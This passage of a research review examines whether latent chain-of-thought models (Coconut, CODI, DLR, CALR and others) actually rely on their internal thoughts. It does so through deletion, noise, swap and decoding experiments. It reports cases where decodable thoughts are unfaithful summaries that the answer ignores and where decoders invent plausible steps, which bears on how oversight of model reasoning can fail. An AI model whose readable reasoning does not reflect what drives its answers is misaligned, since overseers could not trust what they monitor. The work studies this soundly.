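Decoding can also serve as a check on whether a thought has lost part of the problem. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, propose that the question should be recoverable from a good latent state. Their method, ReLAT, needs no reference solution and trains a small set of temporary weights separately on every test question:

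1. The model reads the question and produces 16 latent vectors, each a weighted average of word embeddings.
2. The same model tries to reconstruct the question from these vectors alone.
3. The reconstruction error adjusts the temporary weights, and the process repeats 16 times.
4. The model answers the original question with the adjusted weights, which are then reset.

The loss in the second step is −log p(question | latent vectors). If the vectors for John's problem did not encode the number of books, the model would reconstruct that part of the question poorly, and training would push it to keep the number.

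On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters solved 50.0% by itself and 73.3% with ReLAT. LatentMAS, a method that passes internal states between several agents without checking them, reached 56.7%. Across five tests of mathematics, programming, science and medicine, ReLAT raised the model's average score from 50.9% to 67.1%.

Yuan and colleagues also trained the temporary weights to predict the question directly, without using the latent vectors. This scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 46.7% without any training and 63.3% with ReLAT, so using the vectors seems to help. On medical questions, though, direct training accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

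ReLAT's competition results are fragile. Its lead over LatentMAS on the 2024 AIME is five problems, and its 73.3% score came from the best of four learning rates tried on those same problems. The two neighbouring rates gave 63.3% and 60.0%. ReLAT is also slow, taking 1,168 seconds per problem compared with 434 for the unmodified model.

Reconstruction has more basic limits as a check on reasoning. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee a correct answer, since vectors that merely copy the question would pass perfectly. They still regard it as a necessary condition, which seems too strong. A thought that holds only 1200 pages and 20 pages a day is enough to answer John's question, but nobody could recover from it that there were three books of 400 pages.

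ReLAT also discards the checked vectors before the model answers. The model then writes out its reasoning from the original question using the adjusted weights, so the vectors affect the answer only through their effect on the weights. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence about the reasoning behind the answer. Checking a latent reasoner this way would require keeping the vectors and having the model answer from them.

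## Coconut and CODI: causal tests without a decoding loss

Neither Coconut nor CODI trains its thoughts to be decodable, so both provide a baseline, without a decoding loss, for how much answers depend on thoughts. GPT-2 needs its thoughts for much of the arithmetic it gets right, but it can usually solve logic puzzles without them.

### Deleting the thoughts

The crudest test removes the thoughts by putting the marker that ends latent mode right after the question, so the model has to answer immediately. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model didn't need its thoughts for that task.

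Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped Coconut and CODI models after zero to five of their six thoughts and recorded when the answer settled on the one the model gives after all six. On arithmetic, every model needed some of its thoughts. On ProsQA and an easier set of category puzzles called PrOntoQA, the models rarely needed any. Models that write out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their steps on the same puzzles.

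Coconut's gain on ProsQA puzzles probably came from training on worked solutions, which weakens a well-known argument for continuous thoughts. GPT-2 solves 98.0% of the puzzles with Coconut and 76.0% when it learns to answer immediately. Hao and colleagues suggested that the thoughts explore several branches of a puzzle in parallel, but the model that answers immediately had never seen the worked solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models on the same data to answer in three ways: immediately, with written steps or with thoughts. Coconut's thoughts then gave no advantage on the puzzles, and CODI's made a difference of at most 0.4 points.

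Aswal and colleagues deleted the thoughts of four kinds of GPT-2 model: Coconut, CODI, a mixed-stage Coconut and a fixed-thought control. The mixed-stage version draws some training examples from other stages of the schedule. The control goes through the same stages as Coconut but never feeds a hidden state back, so its thought positions receive the same learned vectors for every question. The figures are accuracies in percent.

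| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, no thoughts | GSM8K | GSM8K, no thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Fixed-thought control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Coconut's fall to 7.7% on arithmetic without its thoughts probably overstates its reliance on them. GPT-2 gets about 16.5% when trained to answer immediately, so part of the fall may come from a format that Coconut was never trained on. CODI still gets 25.6%, perhaps because the same weights were also trained to write out solutions. The mixed-stage model improves without thoughts, probably because it writes out the steps instead, as it did in some of its training examples. Its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% that Aswal and colleagues got from written reasoning.

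Deleting the thoughts also can't show whether a model normally uses them, because a network can have two ways to reach the same answer and rely on one when it loses the other.

### Noise and the strength of supervision

Overwriting the thoughts destroys only their content and keeps their positions. Cui and colleagues added random noise vectors about a hundred times as long as the thought vectors. If the model still answers correctly, that is good evidence that it can manage without the thoughts, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that it needs them, because such large noise may disrupt everything downstream. When they added this noise to the last written token before the answer in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on ProsQA fell from 90.6% to 0.4%. Guessing between the two options would give about 50%, so the model had apparently stopped producing valid answers.

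They used this test to check whether stronger supervision of the thoughts reduces shortcuts, which they define as routes from the question to the answer that bypass the thoughts. Coconut and CODI are weakly supervised. The strongly supervised methods are SIM-CoT, which is built on CODI, and CoLaR, which trains each thought to match the average embedding of about five consecutive tokens of written reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent, with normal accuracy before each arrow and accuracy with noise after it.

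| Method | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, ProsQA | GPT-2, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 → 20.6 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 34.1 → 3.8 | 97.8 → 89.0 |
| CODI | 55.6 → 27.5 | 100 → 99.6 | 43.6 → 8.9 | 80.8 → 80.8 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 → 10.1 | 100 → 97.6 | 42.2 → 7.1 | 80.6 → 75.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.2 → 3.3 | 98.2 → 60.9 | 18.4 → 2.8 | 77.5 → 46.8 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts. Llama's arithmetic results support this, since CODI keeps about half of its accuracy under noise and SIM-CoT keeps less than a fifth. GPT-2's results do not, because Coconut keeps a smaller share of its accuracy than any other method. On the puzzles, SIM-CoT loses at most five points, so training every thought to decode into a step did not make the model depend on its thoughts there. Only CoLaR seems to depend on its thoughts on the puzzles, and it is much less accurate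 at arithmetic than the other methods.

The paper also argues that strong supervision narrows the range of solutions a thought can hold. Its evidence comes mainly from CoLaR. In 100 sampled answers to a problem, the GPT-2 version of CoLaR gave an average of 3.2 different answers, but SIM-CoT gave 13.6, slightly more than CODI's 13.0.

Two changes to Coconut's training, made together, had a larger effect on the puzzles. In the early stages, the modified model learned to predict only the next step, without the later steps or the answer, and in the later stages it kept seeing some earlier examples. Noise then cut its accuracy from 93.6% to 4.4%. With either change alone, accuracy under noise stayed above 93%. Repeated exposure to the answer during training may therefore teach the model to reach it directly. But 4.4% is again far below chance, so the noise must have done more than remove information.

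Zeroing one thought at a time disrupts the model less and shows which thoughts affect the answer. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, did this to Coconut and CODI models with up to 4 billion parameters and let the later thoughts recompute. On GSM8K, zeroing one thought changed 10% to 20% of the answers in several models, and sometimes more. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and larger models were less sensitive than small ones. However, a thought can matter and still have little effect when zeroed if other thoughts contain the same information. CODI's thoughts about Walt's walks contained the number 28 three times, so zeroing one copy would leave two.

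Li and colleagues also measured how much zeroing a thought changed the answer probabilities after each later thought. When a model writes out its steps, most of the influence passes from one step to the next. In the latent models, the influence often skips several thoughts, and in Coconut it often goes straight from an early thought to the last. Thoughts that decode into a sequence of equations may therefore not build on one another in that order.

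### Swapping thoughts between questions

A thought swap uses vectors that the model produces itself, so it avoids much of the disruption that noise causes. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tried it on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on PrOntoQA, with either Coconut's thoughts or written reasoning, and tested on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Swapping the written reasoning between questions changed 53% to 75% of the answers, while swapping the thoughts changed only 8% to 23%. Swapping the thoughts also barely changed accuracy, which went from 60.9% to 61.0% in a Llama 3 model.

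They conclude that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders, but the choice of task weakens the argument. The models were trained to use thoughts only on category puzzles, which Coconut can solve without them, and were never trained to put exam knowledge into their thoughts. Written reasoning also tends to state its answer, so swapping it may give the model a different answer to copy.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pushed the internal vectors towards a happier personality. Steering the written reasoning of a Qwen model this way raised the share of replies with the intended tone from 8% to 94%, while steering the continuous thoughts raised it from 7.5% to 9.5%. This fits the swap results, although the model had not learned to encode tone in the thoughts either.

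*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It describes the thoughts in Coconut and CODI versions of Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, as faithful, compressed encodings of reasoning steps. The thoughts matched the hidden states of written steps much more closely after a linear map than when compared directly. The paper's interventions had the following effects.

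| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Delete all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Delete all but the first thought | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought towards one from a similar training problem | 21.5% |
| Move an early thought in the direction that favours the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Swap all thoughts with another problem's | 2.5% |
| Swap written reasoning with another problem's | 95.0% |

The two edits to an early thought show that it can influence the answer. But the more effective edit uses a direction calculated from the correct answer, which the model doesn't have when it solves a problem. The swap changed only one answer in forty, so the answer hardly depended on which problem the thoughts came from.

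Chang and colleagues nevertheless argue that swapped thoughts transfer a plan, because the direction of the change matched the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. If this is the share of swaps that made the other problem's answer more likely, 48.3% is about chance level.

Better evidence in their favour comes from an edit that doesn't require knowing the answer. They used the linear map to move thoughts slightly closer to the hidden states of written steps, which raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.7 to 1.5 points in all six combinations of model and method. The gains are small. They list tuning results for only one model, and those are identical to its test results, so they may have tuned the edits on the test problems.

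Model size may explain why these models rely so little on their thoughts for arithmetic, while GPT-2 relies on them heavily. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Coconut that Chang and colleagues studied solves 44.8% of GSM8K. Hao and colleagues got 42.2% from a model of that size without any reasoning steps, so Coconut's thoughts may add little at this size.

### Restoring thoughts and editing a few directions

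Deletion and noise test whether an answer survives without the thoughts. Aswal and colleagues also tested whether the thoughts are enough to bring an answer back. They ran a model on one problem and recorded its internal states, then ran it on a second problem with a different answer and copied in the recorded states at chosen positions. This amounts to a thought swap, layer by layer, with a score for how much of the first problem's answer returns:

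recovery = 1 − (distance after copying) / (distance before copying)

Distance here means how far the model's answer probabilities are from those in the first run. If copying reduces the distance from 4 to 1, the recovery is 0.75.

On ProsQA, copying the states at the question restored the original answer, and copying the thoughts had no effect. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts together gave the strongest recovery for both Coconut and CODI, while copying single thoughts recovered little. This is good evidence that the thoughts can determine the answer to an arithmetic problem even when the question implies a different answer. But the copied thoughts may already contain the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the answer depends on the intermediate steps.

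A further experiment edited only part of each thought. Aswal and colleagues calculated which directions in the vector affect the training loss most, and kept enough of them to cover 95% of the total effect. If s is the part of a thought that lies along these directions, the edit is:

new thought = old thought + (α − 1) × s

Setting α to 0 removes the sensitive part, and larger values amplify it, up to 100 times. The control scales an equal number of random directions in the same way.

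On arithmetic, removing the sensitive part made every model less accurate, while removing the random part had no effect. On ProsQA, removal made no difference, but strong amplification changed the answers of Coconut and the fixed-thought control. These changes were more frequent along the sensitive directions than along random ones. Aswal and colleagues conclude that models use thoughts to varying degrees, and that a thought can influence an answer even when the model doesn't need it.

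The arithmetic result is solid evidence that the model relies on particular directions in its continuous thoughts. The amplification result is weaker evidence, because thoughts with one part magnified many times over don't occur in normal use, and a model that they disrupt may still ignore ordinary thoughts. Finding the sensitive directions also doesn't reveal what they represent, and a decoder may read a different part of the vector.

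### Readable patterns and controls

Much of the case for reasoning in continuous thoughts rests on patterns that people can read in them. On ProsQA, Coconut's predictions after each thought put increasing probability on the categories that lead to the right answer, which Hao and colleagues took as a sign of parallel search. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the fixed-thought control, which has no feedback between thoughts, while the mixed-stage Coconut, which does, shows the reverse.

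On arithmetic, the control's thoughts, when read through the output layer, contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did, although the control solved far fewer problems. Readable results therefore don't show that a model relies on the feedback between thoughts to solve a problem. The control may still use these results, because later positions can draw on its thoughts, and deleting the thoughts lowers its accuracy by five points.

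Readings of the thoughts give some indication of whether the model's answer is right. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete correct solution in the thoughts for most correct answers, but for only 24% to 36% of wrong ones.

They also developed a method that works without a reference solution. In the problem about John's three books, a thought that reads as 1200 might stand for 3×400. To check this, they change 400 to 500 in the question and see whether the reading changes to 1500. Each step gets three such checks. On 460 problems, they fully confirmed a solution for 93% of the correct answers from the GPT-2 version of Coconut when each step had to pass one check, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. The rates were up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. The rates for the Llama version of Coconut were up to 49 points lower than for the GPT-2 version.

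These checks make coincidence an unlikely explanation for the readings. They show that the thought changes with the question, but a parallel summary would do the same. The wrong answers are a reason for caution, because in about a quarter to a third of them the thoughts contained a correct solution that the model did not use. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that an incorrect solution was more prominent in these cases.

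### Shortcuts and changes during training

A model that bypasses its thoughts may still reason correctly while it processes the question, or it may rely on a superficial cue that usually goes with the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested for such reliance by training a Coconut model with 8 billion parameters on MMLU questions whose correct answer was option C 75% of the time. When it answered incorrectly, it chose C about 70% of the time, compared with 30% after training on balanced data.

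They ran a similar experiment on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. They added a passage to every training question that was about the correct answer but did not state it outright. The model then answered nearly all test questions correctly when they came with such a passage, 13% when they had no passage, and almost none when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages stayed slightly above 60% in all three cases.

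Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Coconut, but they did not train a model with written reasoning on the same biased data, and such a model might well have learned the same cues. They point out that mistakes matching the misleading passage rose from 20% after the first pass through the data, when the model still wrote out its reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced continuous thoughts. But by then the model had also seen the biased data twice.

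Jin and colleagues' edited ProsQA puzzles are a cleaner test, because changing one sentence makes the other category correct. On puzzles it had originally answered correctly, GPT-2 switched to the new correct answer 72.5% of the time with written reasoning, 16.6% with Coconut, 3.8% with CODI and 0.3% when it answered immediately. On a matched set of 345 puzzles, the selected Coconut model was right 96.8% of the time after an edit that left the answer unchanged and 20.9% after one that reversed it. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have been relying on cues in the unedited sentences.

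When Jin and colleagues held a Coconut model at the second training stage for six extra passes through the data, its responsiveness to edits stayed level. It then dropped in the first pass of the third stage. The drop was largest for three-step puzzles, which lose their last written step at that stage. So the drop comes from removing written steps, not from longer training. Two more GPT-2 runs showed the same drop, and the responsiveness of a one-billion-parameter Llama model declined over the same stages. CODI, which has no stages, hardly responded to edits at any point in training.

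Even before the drop, Coconut seems to have followed the edits mainly through its remaining written steps. Jin and colleagues swapped thoughts between the original and edited versions of each puzzle at three points in training, including one just before the drop. Only two of 2,430 answers changed, whether they swapped the first two thoughts or all of them. A model can therefore answer an edited question correctly while its thoughts contribute almost nothing to the answer.

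The trend also depends on the form of the answer. Jin and colleagues trained separate GPT-2 Coconut models on the same GSM8K problems, one with two answer options and one without. They then replaced all the thoughts with noise of the same length, which is far milder than the noise Cui and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

| Task | Early in training | Late in training |
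|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, two options | 31.6 | 10.1 |
| GSM8K, no options | 64.1 | 87.4 |

The levels are not directly comparable, since even a random choice between two options would leave about half the answers unchanged, but the opposite trends are still informative. When a question offers options, the model may learn to recognize the right answer without working it out, and so rely less on its thoughts. This would help explain why reliance is so low on ProsQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, which all offer options. In this comparison, Coconut also beat written reasoning only on the version with options, by 86.8% to 82.8%, and lost without options, by 35.6% to 44.6%.

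Finally, Jin and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of responsiveness on ProsQA by adding a small decoding loss. It trained each thought to predict, through the output layer, the first token of the category that the replaced step had reached. This raised the share of edits that the finished model followed from 10% to 30%, and also improved accuracy on the original puzzles. When they combined the loss with examples from earlier stages, accuracy was 96%, compared with 90% for standard training, and the model followed 28% of the edits. So even with thoughts trained to name the result of each step, the model failed to follow about 70% of the edits, compared with about 28% for a model that writes out its reasoning.

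## DLR and CALR: readable codes that the answer ignored, and a repair

Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR) trains its internal states to be readable, but when a rival team deleted those states from a copy of DLR, the copy remained almost as accurate. DLR reasons in discrete codes, which it picks from a fixed list much as an ordinary model picks words, so it is not a continuous-thought model. It is still a close comparison because its training also treats correct answers and decodable reasoning as separate goals. The rival team's own method, Continuous Anchored Latent Reasoning (CALR), keeps continuous thoughts and trains them with a reader that must find the answer without seeing the question.

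### Written reasoning as an image

Both methods build on optical compression, which stores text as an image. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors, which can be much shorter than the text's token sequence. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025), a technical report by Haoran Wei, Yaofeng Sun and Yukun Li, describes a model that recovers text from about one vector for every ten text tokens.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Render-of-Thought*, applied this to reasoning. They draw each written solution as a single line of black text on a white strip 32 pixels high. The vision encoder of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text, turns the strip into target vectors. Training then has two stages:

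1. The language model stays frozen. A small added network learns to convert its hidden states into vectors close to the targets, and also learns from the answer loss.
2. The small network stays frozen, and the language model learns from the answer loss alone.

At test time there is no image, and the model produces 32 thoughts before answering. The 4-billion-parameter version solves 37.8% of GSM8K, compared with 26.2% when trained to answer immediately and 81.2% with written reasoning.

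The second stage has no loss that keeps the thoughts close to the picture of the solution. Wang and colleagues describe the reasoning as "explicit and traceable", but they support this with heat maps and similarity scores, not decoded text. The scores show that the thoughts become almost identical after a certain point in the sequence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has finished reasoning by then. Another possibility is that the later thoughts contain little specific to the problem.

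### DLR's codes

Continuous thoughts are hard to train partly because there is no fixed symbol for the model to imitate at each step. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, designed DLR to supply such symbols:

1. DLR draws a written solution as a square image. The encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, the successor to DeepSeek-OCR, turns the image into vectors.
2. A codebook holds 10,000 reference vectors. DLR replaces each vector from the image with the nearest one in the codebook, and the number of that entry is the code.
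3. DeepSeek-OCR2's decoder learns to recover the written solution from the codes. This decoding loss shapes the encoder and the codebook as well as the decoder.
4. The language model gets the 10,000 codes as new words in its vocabulary. Given a question, it learns to write the codes of the solution and then the answer.

A GSM8K solution takes about six codes, compared with 127 tokens of ordinary text. The loss in the last step is the usual one for predicting the next token:

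supervised loss = −log p(codes | question) − log p(answer | question, codes)

The decoder keeps learning during this step, but a stop-gradient prevents its errors from changing the language model. In DLR, the language model learns to match codes that an earlier stage made decodable, whereas SIM-CoT's decoder shapes the model's thoughts directly.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward for a correct answer, a small one for the right format, and a "process" reward for its codes. To compute the process reward, the decoder turns the codes into text, and a frozen copy of the original language model tries to answer the question using this text. The copy also sees the question, so it can answer correctly even when the text is useless. Reinforcement learning raised GSM8K accuracy from 48.0% to 63.3% with the process reward and to 59.6% without it.

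### Decoded steps with the wrong names

Chang and colleagues base their case for interpretability on decoded examples. In one problem, Eliza works 45 hours, earning $10 an hour for the first 40 and 1.2 times as much for overtime. In the decoded text, "Ethan has 40*10 = 400", somebody receives "extra comic pays", and five hours bring in 5×12=60. The model correctly answers 460. In the decoded text for another problem, a runner covers 540 miles instead of 540 metres. In a third problem, two people share nine pizzas of ten slices each, and the decoded text ends with "45 people at the party".

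The paper calls such errors inconsequential because the arithmetic is right. They probably arise because six codes from a list of 10,000 can carry no more information than 24 decimal digits, and the numbers in a solution can take up much of that. The decoder then has to fill in names and wording from the general language patterns it has learned.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, found that the original DeepSeek-OCR filled gaps in this way. At its highest compression, it averaged 88% precision on ordinary text but only 20% on random letters. With more vectors per page, the figures were 98% and 62%. When they replaced "Speaker" with "Squeaker", the model read it as "Square". They did not test DeepSeek-OCR2, but DLR compresses text much further than ordinary document reading does.

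A wrong name does little harm if an overseer knows that the codes omit names. But a decoder that makes up plausible names can also make up plausible arithmetic, and the overseer can't tell from the text which parts came from the codes.

One of the paper's examples has this problem. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to look after, and it yields 2,256,855 lemons a year that sell for $1.50 each. The question is how many years it takes to start earning money. The decoded text multiplies 90 by 1.5 and the result by 12, and the model correctly answers 1. The text doesn't mention the number of lemons, and its calculations don't lead to 1. Chang and colleagues attribute this to decoding noise and conclude from their examples that the codes are a "reliable causal carrier" of the computation. Decoded examples can't establish a causal claim, and here the model may well have got the answer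 directly from the question.

The DLR paper comes closest to an intervention in its experiment on when to stop. Cutting the model off after four codes lowered its average accuracy over four tests from 63.2% to 50.8%. This suggests that the model uses its codes after reinforcement learning, although an abrupt cut may also disrupt it.

### Deleting and swapping the codes

*CALR* tested reliance more directly by changing the codes or thoughts that a model receives when it answers 300 random GSM8K problems. It tested its own copy of DLR, trained without the reinforcement learning, and the released Render-of-Thought model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

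| Change before the answer | DLR | Render-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 43 |
| Another problem's codes or thoughts | 53 | 42 |
| One fixed set for every problem | 53 | 43 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 52 | 1 |
| Codes or thoughts deleted | 51 | 1 |
| Question hidden, own codes or thoughts kept | 1 | 2 |

The DLR copy barely used its codes, but they were still somewhat readable. The decoded text contained 53% of the arithmetic steps for the right problem, compared with 13% of the steps for a different problem. This is the clearest example so far of a parallel summary.

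Render-of-Thought fails when its thoughts are deleted, but replacing them with thoughts from another problem left 98% of its answers unchanged. The thoughts seem to signal that the model should now answer, while the content of the answer seems to come from the question. Someone who ran only the deletion test would have concluded that the model depends on the reasoning in its thoughts.

The CALR team used DeepSeek-OCR2's decoder to read every system's thoughts. It recovered only 1% of the steps from Render-of-Thought's thoughts, but this comparison is unfair because Render-of-Thought trained its thoughts to resemble the output of a different vision encoder. The swap result doesn't have this weakness, since it involves no decoder.

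DLR's starting accuracy in this experiment differs from the figures elsewhere in the same paper. The main results list the 48.0% that Chang and colleagues published, but the CALR team's copy scored 44.0% on all 1,319 problems and 53.0% on the sample of 300. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole nine-point difference, because a random sample of that size has a standard error of about three points. Pooling DLR's codes into six for the intervention may also have changed the model's behaviour. Render-of-Thought's gap is smaller, with 37.8% published, 38.2% on the full set and 43.0% on the sample.

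These differences make it less certain that the copy behaves like the original, but they don't undermine the comparison between rows, which all use the same setup. The CALR team also had an interest in finding a flaw in DLR, while one of its members, Zheng Wei, co-wrote Render-of-Thought. Nobody has run these tests on DLR after reinforcement learning, the version that Chang and colleagues present as their full method.

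With its codes deleted, the DLR copy still solved 51% of the problems, about twice as many as a model trained to answer immediately. Learning to write the codes may have improved the layers that work out the answer from the question. SIM-CoT's decoder may have a similar effect. A gain this large is worth checking in an independent replication.

Other teams have found the same pattern in models that answer questions about images. In *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, Park, Jung and Kang (2026) replaced the thoughts of UniVLR, which also learns from rendered reasoning, and the model's accuracy changed by at most half a point. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four more models on two sets of image questions. For every model and test set, at least one kind of uninformative replacement kept accuracy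 within two points of normal. Giving the models ideal thoughts, computed from the relevant part of the image, hardly helped.

### Why both losses can be satisfied without reliance

The usual objective allows a model to ignore its thoughts, and this can be proved. Write x for the question, y for the answer, c for the written steps and G(x) for the thoughts that the model produces from the question. With z = G(x), the objective is

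loss = −log p(y | x, z) + λ × decoding loss(z, c)

Take any trained model, however good. Now define a second model that produces the same thoughts but answers with the probabilities

p′(y | x, z) = p(y | x, G(x)) for every z

On every training example, z equals G(x), so both models give the same answer probabilities and have the same answer loss. They produce the same thoughts, so their decoding losses are equal too. But the right-hand side doesn't contain z, so the second model gives the same answer whatever thoughts someone puts into it. The CALR paper generalizes the argument by defining the family of answer models that respond identically to every set of thoughts the system can produce.

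Suppose a baker makes 6 trays of 8 rolls and sells 20, and we want to know how many are left. The steps are 6×8=48 and 48−20=28. One model reads the answer from its thoughts, and the other works it out again from the question. In the last row, both models receive the thoughts from a version with 7 trays, where the steps are 7×8=56 and 56−20=36.

| | Answers from the thoughts | Answers from the question |
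|---|---|---|
| Decoded steps | 6×8=48, 48−20=28 | 6×8=48, 48−20=28 |
| Decoding loss | 0 | 0 |
| Answer | 28 | 28 |
| Answer loss | 0 | 0 |
| Answer after the swap | 36 | 28 |

Training never includes the swap, so it doesn't favor the first model over the second. Adding more problems of the same kind doesn't help, because both models give the same answers to those too. DLR's process reward doesn't help either, since it depends only on the question and the codes, which are the same for both models.

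The proof shows that a model can answer correctly and have decodable thoughts without relying on them. It doesn't show that training will always produce such a model, and GPT-2 often does rely on its thoughts for arithmetic. Cui and colleagues looked at which positions Coconut attends to most as it writes its answer. In a ProsQA puzzle these were all in the question, while in a GSM8K problem they were mostly thoughts. The paper shows only one example of each, and attention to a position is weak evidence that the model uses it.

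Experiments by Viveiros and colleagues help clarify when bypassing happens. In most of the training data they examined, the thoughts represented a part of the image that the model could already see. They retrained one model with that part blacked out, so that only the thoughts contained it. The model then scored 75% with informative thoughts and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones. Without the blacking out, scores were between 78% and 80% with either kind of thought. So a model can learn to use its thoughts when they provide something it can't easily get from the input. In arithmetic, by contrast, the question always contains everything needed for the answer.

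### CALR's question-blind reader

The CALR team set two requirements for a latent reasoner. Latent reliance means that removing the thoughts changes the model's answer probabilities. Reasoning capability means that the thoughts decode into a valid solution of the problem. They report that Render-of-Thought meets the first requirement and DLR meets the second.

A model could pass both tests without its decoded text being a faithful reading. Its answer could depend on some thoughts being present, as in Render-of-Thought, and those thoughts could contain readable steps, as in DLR, yet swapping them might never change the answer. The team's swap experiments are therefore more demanding than their formal definition.

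CALR's main change is to hide the question from the part of the system that supplies the answer loss. Training goes as follows:

1. The frozen DeepSeek-OCR2 encoder turns a picture of the reference solution into 256 vectors. A small network compresses them into 32 reference thoughts, giving more of the 32 to denser parts of the page, and learns to do this so that the frozen decoder can recover the text.
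2. A reader, which is a Qwen3-VL model with some added weights, learns to write the answer and the solution from the reference thoughts alone. The researchers then freeze it.
3. A producer, built on the same Qwen3-VL model, receives only the question and learns to generate 32 thoughts that the frozen reader and decoder can use.
4. The producer first generates all its thoughts at once. It then learns to generate them in four blocks of eight, with each block building on the earlier ones. For the last three blocks, training hides the question from the producer half the time.

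If r is the reader, q the frozen decoder, and η and λ are weights, the producer's basic loss is

loss = −log r(answer | thoughts) − η log r(steps | thoughts) − λ log q(steps | thoughts)

The construction from the proof no longer works because the reader does not see the question x. If it received the same thoughts for a problem with six trays and one with seven, it would have to give the same answer to both. The thoughts must therefore carry information about the particular problem. That information could be the finished answer, as in PLaT's last group of thoughts. Hiding the question therefore does not force the answer to depend on the intermediate steps.

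If the reader and producer were trained together, they could develop a format that the decoder can't read. Freezing the reader after training it on decodable reference thoughts also makes this less likely, although the producer could still find vectors that work with the reader in some unintended way.

CALR comes in two versions. In the decoupled version, the frozen reader also answers at test time, without access to the question. In the unified version, the same Qwen3-VL model produces the thoughts and answers from them, with access to the question. To keep the model from relying on the question, training masks it from the answering part always in the first pass through the data, half the time in the second, and 30% of the time after that. The reader without access to the question still provides an additional training loss.

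Hiding the question is an older idea. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) trained language models to answer from their written reasoning alone. GSM8K accuracy rose from 19.6% to 57.1%, and across several tasks the models came within three or four points of versions that had access to the question. Their answers also depended more on that reasoning, measured by how much corrupting it lowered the probability of the right answer. *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) gradually blocks the answer from attending to the image and the question, so that it has to use the thoughts.

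The constraint can reduce accuracy if a model isn't designed for it. Park and colleagues retrained existing image models so that information from the image could reach the answer only through the thoughts. The score of one of these models, LVR, fell from 81.2% to 35.6% on a test of fine visual detail. Their own model scored 81.2% under the same restriction, but it has no decoding loss, so its answers depend on states that it was never trained to make readable.

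### Accuracy and ablations

The unified version of CALR solves 63.8% of GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 81.2% for written reasoning. It uses 32 thoughts, while the written solutions average 127 tokens. It is well ahead of Render-of-Thought (37.8%) and DLR without reinforcement learning (48.0%), but only half a point ahead of DLR with reinforcement learning. On GSM-Hard, which uses the GSM8K problems with larger numbers, CALR scores 16.8% and written reasoning 53.4%.

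The decoupled version scores 62.1% on GSM8K, so hiding the question from the answering part lowers accuracy by less than two points. The team trained the following simpler versions of unified CALR to see which parts matter.

| How the model produces its thoughts | Loss from the question-blind reader | Question masking | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | no | no | 39.7 |
| All at once | yes | no | 46.8 |
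| All at once | yes | yes | 52.2 |
| In blocks | only before the blocks | no | 53.7 |
| In blocks | only before the blocks | yes | 56.3 |
| In blocks | throughout | yes | 63.8 |

With neither the reader's loss nor the masking, the model does about as well as Render-of-Thought. Each adds several points when the model produces its thoughts all at once, and keeping the reader's loss during the block stage adds another 7.5 points. These figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show which change made the model rely on its thoughts.

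Most of the remaining errors seem to arise when the producer generates the thoughts. The frozen reader answers 96.7% of the problems correctly from reference thoughts and 62.5% from the producer's. But reference thoughts come from a complete written solution, whose last equation usually contains the answer, so the reader may be doing little more than copying a number.

### Swapped thoughts and substituted steps

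The team ran the same interventions on unified CALR as on DLR and Render-of-Thought. When the model received another problem's thoughts but could still see the right question, its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 1.4%, and only 1.3% of its answers stayed the same. When it had its own thoughts but the question was hidden, its accuracy was 61.9%. This is strong evidence that unified CALR, the version that could have used the question instead, relies on its thoughts.

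DeepSeek-OCR2's decoder recovered 74% of the current problem's intermediate values from CALR's thoughts, and 7% when the team compared the same text with a different problem's solution. A value counted only if it appeared with the right calculation. For Walt's walks, "adding 4 to 24 gives 28" would count, but 28 alone would not. The comparison with DLR's 53% favors CALR, which trained against this decoder, whereas DLR as published trains its own version. The 74% is an average over all problems, so we can't tell from it whether wrong answers come with steps that would explain them.

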